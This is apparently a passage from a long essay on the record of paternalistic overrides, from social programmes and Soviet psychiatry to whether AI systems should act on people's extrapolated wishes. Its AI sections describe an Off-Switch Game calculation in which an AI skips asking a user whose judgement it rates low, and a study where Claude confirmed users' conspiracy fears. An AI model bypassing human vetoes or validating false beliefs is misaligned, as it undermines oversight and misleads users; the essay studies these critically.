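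Trials of smaller projects gave similar results. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that the government's education research institute had 90 projects tested, and close to 90 percent had weak or no positive effects. The figure was about 75 percent for projects tested by the Department of Labor. These trials mostly compared a project with the services people could already get, so a disappointing result means the project was no better than those services, not that it was worse than nothing.

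The sociologist Peter Rossi had noticed the pattern by 1987. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, he proposed an "iron law" that the expected effect of a large social programme is zero. He also proposed a more hopeful "zinc law", that "only those programs that are likely to fail are evaluated". If the zinc law were true, selection bias would explain the poor results, because nobody would test a programme that obviously worked.

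Selection probably explains only part of the disappointing results. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* points out that programmes experts considered among the best available have also disappointed in trials. One of these gave intensive help to the heaviest users of health care in Camden, New Jersey, and had attracted admiring coverage in the New Yorker. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, argues that most criminal justice reforms show little lasting effect in rigorous tests. In her view, people's circumstances tend to push them back towards the path they were already on. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* replies that she has mostly missed the overall picture by focusing on details, and that such trials have made a big difference.

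Rigorous earlier evidence is evidently a much better guide to whether a programme will work than experts' approval. An American fund for innovation in education paid for projects that all showed promise and that outside reviewers had rated. According to The Hechinger Report's *Only a quarter of federally funded education innovations benefited students*, 26 percent of the evaluations found a benefit for pupils' academic results and no harm. Good Science Project reports that 15 percent of the new ideas worked, compared with 56 percent of the programmes that already had rigorous evidence behind them when the fund paid to expand them.

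Some programmes may appear to have failed only because the tests were weak. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) reports that the margins of error in large education trials were often too wide to show whether a programme worked. The typical result would have been less than twice as likely if the programme did nothing as if it had an effect. A national average can also hide good local projects, as Straight Talk on Evidence notes about Head Start.

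Most people in these programmes, or their parents, had chosen to take part, so the failures mainly wasted money and time. Planners who impose a programme might do worse than these figures suggest, because they can't learn from people's decisions to stay away. Vital City's article on "can't miss" programmes suggests adding to each trial a group that receives the cost of the programme in cash. A compulsory programme that does no better than the cash is hard to justify.

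### How much journals exaggerate

Research on nudges, which do not override anyone, shows how far expert confidence can exceed results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, that had been run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to public services. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what its designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

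The nudge units' trials differed somewhat in topic and method, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a reminder letter really raises the share of people who claim a benefit by 1.4 points, and a small trial has a margin of error of 6 points. The trial's result will be statistically significant only if it happens to exceed 6 points. If journals accept only significant successes, every trial they publish will exaggerate the letter's effect at least fourfold.

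A re-examination of a large collection of published nudge studies supports the same conclusion. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates their average effect at 0.17 standard deviations after correcting for selective publication and p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant). Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.53.

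Specialists also expect too much when they make their own forecasts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares their forecasts with the results of three sets of experiments, and the specialists overestimated the effects in all three. In one experiment, people earned money by scoring points on a task. Economists predicted that paying them two weeks late would lower the average score of about 2,000 by 71 points, but it fell by only 25.

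### How sure does an overrider need to be?

A failure rate does not settle whether an override is worthwhile, because some failures are much worse than others. Suppose that, compared with leaving people alone, an override brings them a gain G if the overrider is right and a loss L if the overrider is wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the override pays on average only if pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which is the same as:

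p > L / (L + G)

Someone who overrides another person's choice needs to be right more than half the time if the gain from being right equals the loss from being wrong, more than 90 percent of the time if the loss would be nine times the gain, and only slightly more than 10 percent of the time if the gain would be nine times the loss. A seat belt is a small inconvenience to a driver who never needs it, so a belt law can be worthwhile even though most drivers will never have a serious crash. A lobotomy could destroy a personality for good, so surgeons needed to be much surer than they could have been.

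Forcing people may do harm even when the overrider is right, for example by frightening them or making them distrust doctors. If C is the harm from the coercion itself, the threshold rises to (L + C) / (L + G). With a gain (G) of 10, a loss (L) of 10 and a C of 4, the overrider needs to be right more than 70 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

In these formulas, p is how often overriders are right, not how sure they feel. If doctors feel 95 percent sure but are right in only 60 percent of such cases, p is 60 percent.

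An average can also depend almost entirely on a few disasters. If 95 of 100 overrides each bring a gain of 1 and the other five each bring a loss of 100, the overriders are right 95 percent of the time, but people end up worse off by 405 in total. Many years of useful safety laws might not make up for one Great Leap Forward. Conversely, a policy that usually achieves nothing could be worth trying if it occasionally saves a great many lives. The calculation also leaves out objections based on rights.

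### What range do the counts support?

| Reference class | Result | How it differs from confident overrides for people's own good |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrats, 1858–2010 (Rizio and Skali) | 6.8% unusually bad for growth and 3.3% unusually good, with 2.5% of each expected by chance | Many did not aim at people's good; most rulers' effects are too small to detect |
| Established medical practices in one journal (Prasad and colleagues) | 40% reversed, 38% confirmed | Most patients had agreed; researchers may test doubtful practices first |
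| Established medical practices in three journals (Herrera-Perez and colleagues) | 24% reversed | Same defects |
| Established cancer practices (*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*) | 13% reversed | Same defects, and only one field |
| Whole US federal programmes (Straight Talk on Evidence) | 11 of 13 had no lasting benefit | Most people took part willingly; very few cases |
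| US education projects (Straight Talk on Evidence) | Close to 90% had weak or no benefit | Little coercion; some trials were too imprecise to detect a benefit |
| US education innovation fund (Good Science Project) | No clear benefit from 85% of new ideas and 44% of previously tested ones | Little coercion; many evaluations were not high-quality trials |
| Nudges (DellaVigna and Linos) | Effect at scale about a sixth of that in journals | Nobody overridden; measures exaggeration, not failure |

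None of the classes in the table consists of confident overrides for people's own good, so they can't give a single failure rate for those overrides. Excluding autocrats and nudges, the share of interventions with no clear benefit ranges from about one in eight for established cancer treatments to about nine in ten for education projects. Forcing a well-tested treatment on someone who refuses it probably belongs towards the lower end of that range, and imposing an untested plan on a whole population towards the upper end. An override that could harm people nine times as much as it could help them would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to do more good than harm on average. Even in cancer medicine, at most 87 percent of the established practices that researchers tested held up, so such an override needs better evidence than the general record of any group of experts in the table.

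## Why did some overrides fail and others succeed?

Historians and economists have blamed failed overrides on planners' ignorance, rulers who silenced their critics, experts who treated objections as symptoms, self-interest, and the size of some schemes. Each cause fits several of the worst cases, but none fits all of them.

### What planners could not know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge. But he thought most economic decisions also depend on particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each know a few of these circumstances, and much of what they know soon goes out of date.

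Prices put some of this knowledge to use. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it even if they don't know why the price rose. A planner who rations tin instead has to find out who could most easily do without it, and each manufacturer knows only part of the answer. Hayek was writing about how to run an economy, but his argument also applies to a government that tells farmers where to live, because each family knows things about its own fields that no official does.

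Better data would solve part of the problem. Hayek thought such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians lump together things whose differences in location and quality may matter. That was truer in 1945 than now, when a government could map the soil and floods of every field in Tanzania. Officials with such maps would have had less excuse for putting villages on dry land. A cheap survey could have shown World Bank staff what people in Nairobi believed about vaccines. But Hayek also wrote that only individuals know how much their different goals matter to them, and a soil map does not show how much a family would give up to stay near its relatives. People also have reason to mislead officials who may use the answers against them, which is why Chinese planners did not let villages' own harvest reports set their grain quotas.

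Ignorance of local circumstances does little harm when general knowledge is enough. Parliament didn't need to know about individual infants when it made smallpox vaccination compulsory, because the disease threatened nearly every unvaccinated child. Some rulers, however, knew enough to stop but carried on. Stalin, for example, dismissed Sholokhov's account of officials torturing villagers to find grain.

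### Rulers without critics

According to Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. He attributes this mainly to incentives. Famine victims are usually poor, so a government can save them by giving them income to buy food, for example through paid public work. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and newspapers has a strong reason to do this. India's last famine was in 1943, four years before independence from Britain. India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, had severe droughts or other disasters but no famine. China's government left the policies of the Great Leap Forward uncorrected for three years while millions died.

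Critics also give a government information, as Mao seems to have recognised afterwards. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him as saying, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". He wanted better reports to guide central control, but he did not want elections.

Myhrvold-Hanssen nevertheless thinks Sen overstated his case. Officials declared a famine in the Indian state of Bihar in April 1967, during a drought. Labourers in the worst areas were eating about 1,200 calories a day, and registered deaths that year were 34 percent higher than in 1968. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, yet it had a severe famine in the south. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) describes another famine in a country with a free press, where the government was already paying attention to food supplies.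 Rubin blames the government's worsening relations with foreign donors when it badly needed their help.

These cases show that democracy does not always prevent famine, although none of them was nearly as deadly as the Soviet or Chinese famines. Sudan's famine suggests that democracy may fail to protect groups with little political influence. Southerners were underrepresented in the national assembly, and the press largely ignored them. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) argues that a government that wants only to maximise its political support can have good reason to let a famine kill. Free speech therefore protects people much better if the government needs their support. But newspapers can also put pressure on unelected governments. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that Nigeria's fairly free newspapers helped bring aid to its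 drought-stricken north in 1973, when the army ruled the country.

A party or legislature that can restrain the ruler may provide some of the same protection within an autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) studied up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. It separated autocracies in which one person or a small elite held nearly all the power, such as Mobutu's Zaire, from those with working constraints, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party. Average growth was 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in constrained autocracies and 1.37 percent under personal rule. A country that grows one percentage point faster each year ends up 64 percent richer after fifty years than it otherwise would have been.

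Blattman and colleagues then adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics, worldwide shocks and the slumps that often precede a change of regime. Where autocracies still did worse than democracies, the difference was concentrated under personal rule. One explanation they offer is that people tell a feared ruler what he wants to hear, and that such rulers prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. But they did not measure how well informed rulers were. Depending on how they defined personal rule, they found either less private investment under it, or worse schooling and higher child mortality. Gehlbach told the University of Chicago Harris School (2025) that a government's ability to make credible commitments matters most. A lack of such commitments could explain low investment even under a well-informed ruler.

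The finding is also fragile. The growth penalty was statistically significant in only three of the seven pairings of definitions of autocracy and personal rule. The definitions often disagree, for example on whether Mao was a personal ruler. South Korea is a difficult case for any theory that blames failure on silencing critics, since its economy boomed while Park jailed his. But export sales gave his officials one reliable source of feedback.

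### Refusal as a symptom

Someone who takes criticism as proof that the critic is ill cannot benefit from it. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, announced that slaves who ran away had a mental disease, which he named drapetomania. The Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) explains that he considered slavery a therapeutic necessity for the enslaved. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright advised masters to feed and house their slaves well and treat them like children. If any still tried to raise themselves to their master's level, he wrote, "humanity and their own good" required punishing them until they submitted.

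Cartwright claimed that slaves whose masters followed this advice could not run away. He could blame any escape on the master, because he held that both too much familiarity and too much cruelty caused the disease that supposedly made slaves run away. He left no room for the possibility that people ran away because they wanted to be free. He also named a second disease that supposedly made slaves break tools and work badly. Northern doctors thought slavery itself caused this behaviour. Cartwright answered that the disease was more common among free black people, but he counted nearly all of them as ill unless a white person directed them.

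Soviet psychiatrists used similar reasoning. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the country's leader, said that people who called for opposition to Communism were clearly not in a normal mental state. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years, developed the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness that could leave people seeming almost normal. Meanwhile, Western psychiatrists were narrowing their definition of schizophrenia, according to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*.

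*Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (van Voren, 2011) lists "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" as possible symptoms of sluggish schizophrenia. Dissidents who kept complaining therefore made the diagnosis look more convincing. Before this diagnosis existed, Soviet doctors had confined Konstantin Päts, Estonia's president before the Soviet takeover, and treated his insistence that he was president as a symptom.

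Soviet authorities put thousands of dissenters in psychiatric hospitals. The leading psychiatrists knew what they were doing, but van Voren thinks many others believed the dissenters were ill, because they could not otherwise explain why anyone would give up a career and family for an idea. In the mid-1990s the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko helped examine sixty former victims. She found that friends of hers had signed the original diagnoses, and realised she could have made the same diagnoses herself.

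There was plenty of evidence against the diagnosis. In a World Health Organization study, a computer program reclassified schizophrenia cases from Moscow as non-psychotic far more often than cases from any other country. The dissident psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin, who examined 17 victims or potential victims, noticed that dissidents stayed in hospital about as long as the prison sentences they would otherwise have received. This is hard to explain if doctors were releasing people when they recovered.

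The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* reports that an American delegation interviewed 27 current and former patients in 1989, and that Soviet doctors had diagnosed 24 of them with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. One examiner recalled in Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* that his team thought none of the released patients they met had a psychotic illness.

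Soviet officials found ways to dismiss such findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says* reported that, in their reply to the delegation, they suggested the Americans had been wrong to take patients' statements at face value. In *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, Reddaway (1989) told a congressional hearing that officials had released the best-known dissidents by suddenly declaring them cured, so even a release did not count against the diagnosis. *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) reports that, also in 1989, Anatoly Smulevich, a leading researcher on sluggish schizophrenia, argued that doctors could diagnose all dissidents with it.

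This way of reasoning breaks a rule of probability. Let H be the claim that a patient is ill. Before learning whether the patient will protest, a doctor's confidence in H must equal the average of what it would be afterwards, weighted by how likely each response is:

P(H) = P(H | protest) × P(protest) + P(H | no protest) × P(no protest)

Suppose a doctor is 90 percent sure that a patient is ill, thinks there is an 80 percent chance the patient will protest, and would be 95 percent sure after a protest. If x is the doctor's confidence when the patient does not protest, then 0.90 = 0.95 × 0.80 + x × 0.20, so x must be 0.70. A doctor who counts protest as evidence of illness must therefore count acceptance as evidence of health. If the doctor says that acceptance only shows the treatment is working, and stays just as sure of the illness, then a protest cannot make the doctor more sure either.

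Popper (1957), a philosopher of science, observed that followers of Marx and of psychoanalysis found confirmation of their theories everywhere. They blamed disbelief on class interest or on repressions that still needed treatment. People who explain every objection this way cannot correct a mistaken theory, because nothing their critics do can make them less sure of it.

Doctors cannot accept every refusal without question, because a person with severe psychosis may refuse treatment as a result of the illness. Officials in Nepal who called hesitant villagers superstitious were often wrong about them, but they were right that the smallpox vaccine worked. They could test this by counting smallpox cases, whatever they thought of the people who refused vaccination. Soviet psychiatrists, by contrast, used people's dissent both to diagnose them and to confirm the diagnosis.

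### Who gained, and who wanted power

Cartwright wrote for slaveholders, and Soviet hospitals removed the government's critics. People who benefit from a theory can avoid asking whether it is true, so they need not lie about it. As van Voren notes, diagnosing reformism as an illness spared psychiatrists difficult questions about their own behaviour. Obedience also helped them get promoted, and a local clinic could not overturn a senior institution's diagnosis. When a psychiatrist in Tashkent found General Pyotr Grigorenko sane, the authorities flew him to Moscow, where other psychiatrists declared him ill. Reddaway reports that in 1989 a psychiatrist who had committed a man he had never seen told a reporter, "What's one to do, if one's given an order?"

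Schemes that promise to help people may also go wrong because power attracts people who want to use it for their own benefit. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 2017 study by the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, Indian students earned more for reporting higher dice rolls, and those who seemed to cheat were more likely to want a government job. A 2019 study by Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark. A plausible reason for the difference is that dishonest people seek public jobs where they expect to profit from them, and Denmark has little corruption. If so, unchecked power over other people's lives would tend to attract dishonest applicants.

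Self-interest does not explain every failure, though. Nyerere lived modestly, and Danish officials had little to gain personally from fitting IUDs in Greenland.

### Size and permanence

A mistaken plan does more harm when a government imposes it everywhere at once. Suppose a scheme has an even chance of bringing either a gain of 10 to every one of 100 districts or a loss of 10 to every one. Imposing it everywhere either gains 1,000 or loses 1,000, for an average of zero. Trying it in one district first, and extending it only if it works, either gains 1,000 or loses 10, for an average gain of 495.

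Testing a policy first delays any benefits, and it helps only if the trial district is typical, officials measure what matters and they are willing to act on the result. Denmark's trial of the IUD did not stop staff in Greenland from later fitting it without consent, and China's government ignored what it learned in Yicheng.

Permanent changes are riskier because people may discover a mistake too late to reverse it. Calgary could stop adding fluoride to its water and later start again, but no surgeon could reverse a lobotomy. The campaign against smallpox succeeded even though it covered much of the world and nobody can undo a vaccination, but doctors had been using the vaccine for well over a century by then.

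### Six traits compared

The table compares seven overrides widely judged failures with six widely judged successes. The failures include Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. A goal counts as agreed if most of the people affected already wanted it. A result counts as measurable if outsiders could check whether those people had benefited. People count as free to object or leave if they could protest or opt out without severe punishment.

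| Override | Agreed goal | Measurable result | Trial before scale | Reversible | Free to object or leave | Rulers bound by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | | | | | | |
| Soviet collectivisation | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Great Leap communes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Canadian residential schools | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Tanzanian villagization | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
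| Lobotomy | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| IUDs in Greenland | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Prohibition | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Successes** | | | | | | |
| British smallpox vaccination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| American school vaccine rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Seat-belt laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
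| Motorcycle helmet laws | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early fluoridation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| South Korean industrial policy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

A measurable result separates the cases best, since all six successes had one and none of the failures fully did. But this is partly circular, because people are unlikely to agree that a policy worked unless someone can measure its benefits. The next best trait is rulers being bound by the same rule, as they were in five successes and only one failure. Lawmakers who must wear seat belts themselves have a reason to keep the burden small. An agreed goal separates the cases as well as a shared rule does, but it is easier to claim, because almost any goal sounds agreed if officials describe it vaguely enough.

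Freedom to object seems to limit the damage when an override fails, though it separates successes from failures less neatly. Americans could campaign against Prohibition, and it ended after 13 years. People had no such freedom in four of the failures, including both of the great famines.

This comparison is weak evidence about causes. It covers only 13 cases, and someone else could reasonably fill in many of the cells differently. Most of the successes also took place in democracies, where several of these traits tend to occur together, so the table cannot show which of them made the difference. The cases and traits were chosen after the outcomes were known, which makes a perfect match less impressive. A trait assigned at random to six of the 13 cases would match the six successes only once in 1,716 tries, but that figure would be strong evidence only if the cases and traits had been chosen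 beforehand. A fairer test would score new overrides on these traits before anyone knows the results.

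## Does the record apply to AI systems?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Philosophers had used a similar standard to define what is good for a person. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to estimate what everybody would want by that standard and act on the estimate, which could mean setting aside what people asked for at the time.

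In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows it is in box B serves Fred better by giving him that box. This corrects a factual mistake, as Mill's bystander at the bridge did, and it would be just as easy to tell Fred and let him choose again. But Yudkowsky also meant the AI to allow for how people's values would change as they learned and reflected, and nobody can check a prediction about that the way they could check which box holds the diamond.

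Yudkowsky saw some of the danger. He wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed, and to need much stronger evidence for acting than for holding back. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain to your present self why your extrapolated self wants something. At a short distance, a brief explanation would persuade you, but at a long distance you could not follow the explanation at all, so you could not tell a correct estimate of your wishes from a badly mistaken one. He later wrote that nobody should attempt the scheme with the first very advanced AI.

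There may also be no single right answer to estimate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing. For example, people like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the two figures contain the same information. An AI that imagines informing somebody must therefore choose the wording and order of the facts, and its answer may depend on those choices. An AI that talks to people every day also influences what they come to want, so it could make its own estimate come true.

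### When would an AI go ahead without asking?

An AI could override people without ill will. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed when a machine designed purely to serve a person would let that person stop it. Suppose an AI thinks a plan has an 80 percent chance of gaining its user 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing them 10. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the user would veto the plan only when it is bad, asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the AI should ask.

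But if the AI also estimates that people wrongly veto 30 percent of good plans, asking is worth only 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6, and the AI expects a better result from going ahead without asking. A low estimate of the user's judgement is enough to lead it to this conclusion, and colonial officials and party leaders also had a low opinion of the judgement of the people they ruled.

### What AI companies tell their models

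Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both companies try to rule out this kind of override. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document, says that Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest" and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug that way.

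The same document puts safety first, ahead of ethics. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, for instance when someone with the authority to do so tells Claude to stop, and this applies "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The reason given is that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. This rules out the calculation above, at least where oversight is concerned, because a low opinion of people's judgement no longer gives Claude grounds to go ahead. But Askell and colleagues do not regard oversight as more important than being good. They intend this ranking for the current period of AI development, and someone will eventually have to decide when that period is over.

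OpenAI is more direct. Its mission is to benefit humanity, but *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models are supposed to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the rules, says models should help users "make their own best decisions". They should give critical feedback where appropriate, but not steer users with an agenda.

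A chain of command protects users from the model's opinions about what is good for them, but not from the opinions of whoever ranks above them in the chain. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's own judgement, which leaves more room for both kindness and paternalism. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

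Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalism, and distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

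The distinction is sound, but people can change their minds about what they consented to. Suppose a woman asks an AI to stop her from messaging her former husband late at night, and at midnight she tells it to send a message anyway. Psychiatric crisis plans raise the same problem, but doctors must usually show that the patient now lacks the capacity to decide before they follow the plan over the patient's objection. There is not yet an agreed equivalent test for AI systems.

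### How well can models predict individuals?

An AI that cannot predict what people want now is unlikely to know what they would want after long reflection. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and spending. They gave a language model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest as that person's "digital twin". The twins were 71.7 percent accurate on average. When people answered the same questions again a few weeks later, they scored 81.7 percent against their own earlier answers, so the twins were 88 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

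That comparison flatters the twins, because random guessing scored 59.2 percent. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and near misses on other questions earned partial credit. The twins covered only a little over half the distance between guesswork and people's own consistency:

(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56

Some of the errors went in a consistent direction. One question described a hypothetical flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5 percent risk of death. About 45 percent of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. In another task, the twins always chose the option with the best odds, while people chose it only about 30 percent of the time.

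Toubia and colleagues ask whether such twins should count as "improved" humans. A believer in extrapolated preferences could say the twins had worked out what these people would want if they reasoned better, while a sceptic could say the model had given its own answer two thousand times. The survey cannot settle this, but an AI that acted on the twins' answers would have vaccinated at least nine in ten of the people who refused.

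*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same twins to see whether they captured differences between individuals, using 12 experiments in which different people saw different versions of a question. In one, which tested how wording affects choices, the twins on average reacted slightly more strongly to the wording than people did. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The median across the 12 experiments was 0.028, so a person's own twin typically predicted their answer little better than another participant's twin would have.

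This test was hard because people's answers to a single puzzle are partly noise, and a personality profile does little to predict them. Wang and colleagues therefore tried newer models and added questions about political attitudes, which a person's party should help predict. Performance improved in some respects, but not reliably enough for the twins to replace asking people.

A low average error can also come from knowing what people in general are like. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was wrong by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. That improvement need not have come from the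 posts, because two smaller models that saw no posts were wrong by only 0.47. GPT-4 was also much less accurate for the least open quarter of people, with an error of 1.1, than for the most open quarter, with an error of about 0.2.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested models that were old or small by the time the study appeared, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. But any model's average can hide large errors about unusual people, and those are the people an AI relying on averages would most often override.

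For overrides, the accuracy that matters is accuracy about people who disagree with the prediction, since nobody needs to override the others. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, what people say matches their settled view 82 percent of the time, an AI's prediction matches it 72 percent of the time, and the two make errors independently. When they conflict, the chance that the person is right is:

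(0.82 × 0.28) / (0.82 × 0.28 + 0.18 × 0.72) = 0.64

An AI with 90 percent accuracy would be right in about two thirds of such conflicts, so better models could reverse this result. That would still be evidence only that they can predict people's settled views, which is much easier than determining what those views ought to be.

### Conversations that users liked

If an AI's estimates of people's deeper wishes are unreliable, its developers could instead train it to do whatever people approve of at the time, but that has problems too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values.

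Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In some of these, Claude told people who believed a conspiracy was stalking them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Milder cases were concentrated in personal matters, and about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. Users asked Claude whether their partner was abusive, accepted its answer, and sent messages it wrote for them.

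Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave riskier interactions a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study, who thought that counselling had helped them, were similarly unable to see its effects.

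Developers train models on people's ratings, so momentary approval can affect how later models behave. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores responses during training. They had it pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over someone's judgement. It picked responses that did so about as often as random selection would, so the scoring neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

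The ratings are imperfect evidence. Users chose whether to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The study also used a Claude model to classify whether a conversation threatened somebody's values. A transcript seldom reveals this, so the study mostly measured risk rather than harm.

These results do not give an AI a reason to override its users. Most of the users had asked for verdicts and scripts, and some who regretted the messages they sent said they should have listened to their own intuition. They had deferred too much to an AI's judgement, so giving the AI more authority seems unlikely to help. It would make more sense to help people work out what they think before they act, and to ask for their rating some weeks afterwards.

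### The argument over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control once it is better than any person at preventing disasters or stopping people from harming themselves. They give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

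Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. But Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

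Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination to become more efficient or secure. He said the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios, which published the original report, stood by it.

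Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and ruling is useful. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, so the AI handles only the means, and people can judge its safety by counting crashes. A law banning people from driving would override their choice, although it would mainly protect other road users. But a government could hand AI one task at a time, such as assessing benefit claims, allocating hospital beds and deciding which psychiatric patients to detain, until AI made most of the decisions that govern some people's lives. Whether the AI is completing tasks or ruling then depends on whether the people affected can refuse, appeal and take the task back.

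People may also lose the ability to object to what AI systems do, even if no one decides to take it away. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within a couple of decades people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A right to object would then be of little use, because people couldn't tell what the system had done.

### How an AI might do better than human rulers

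The strongest reason to doubt that the record applies to AI is that many overrides failed because the people in charge knew too little. Tanzanian planners spent a day or less on each village, while an AI could read every soil survey and talk to every farmer in the farmer's own language. Hayek thought no central authority could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. But a system that millions of people consult about their work, health and families could gather much more of it than any ministry has.

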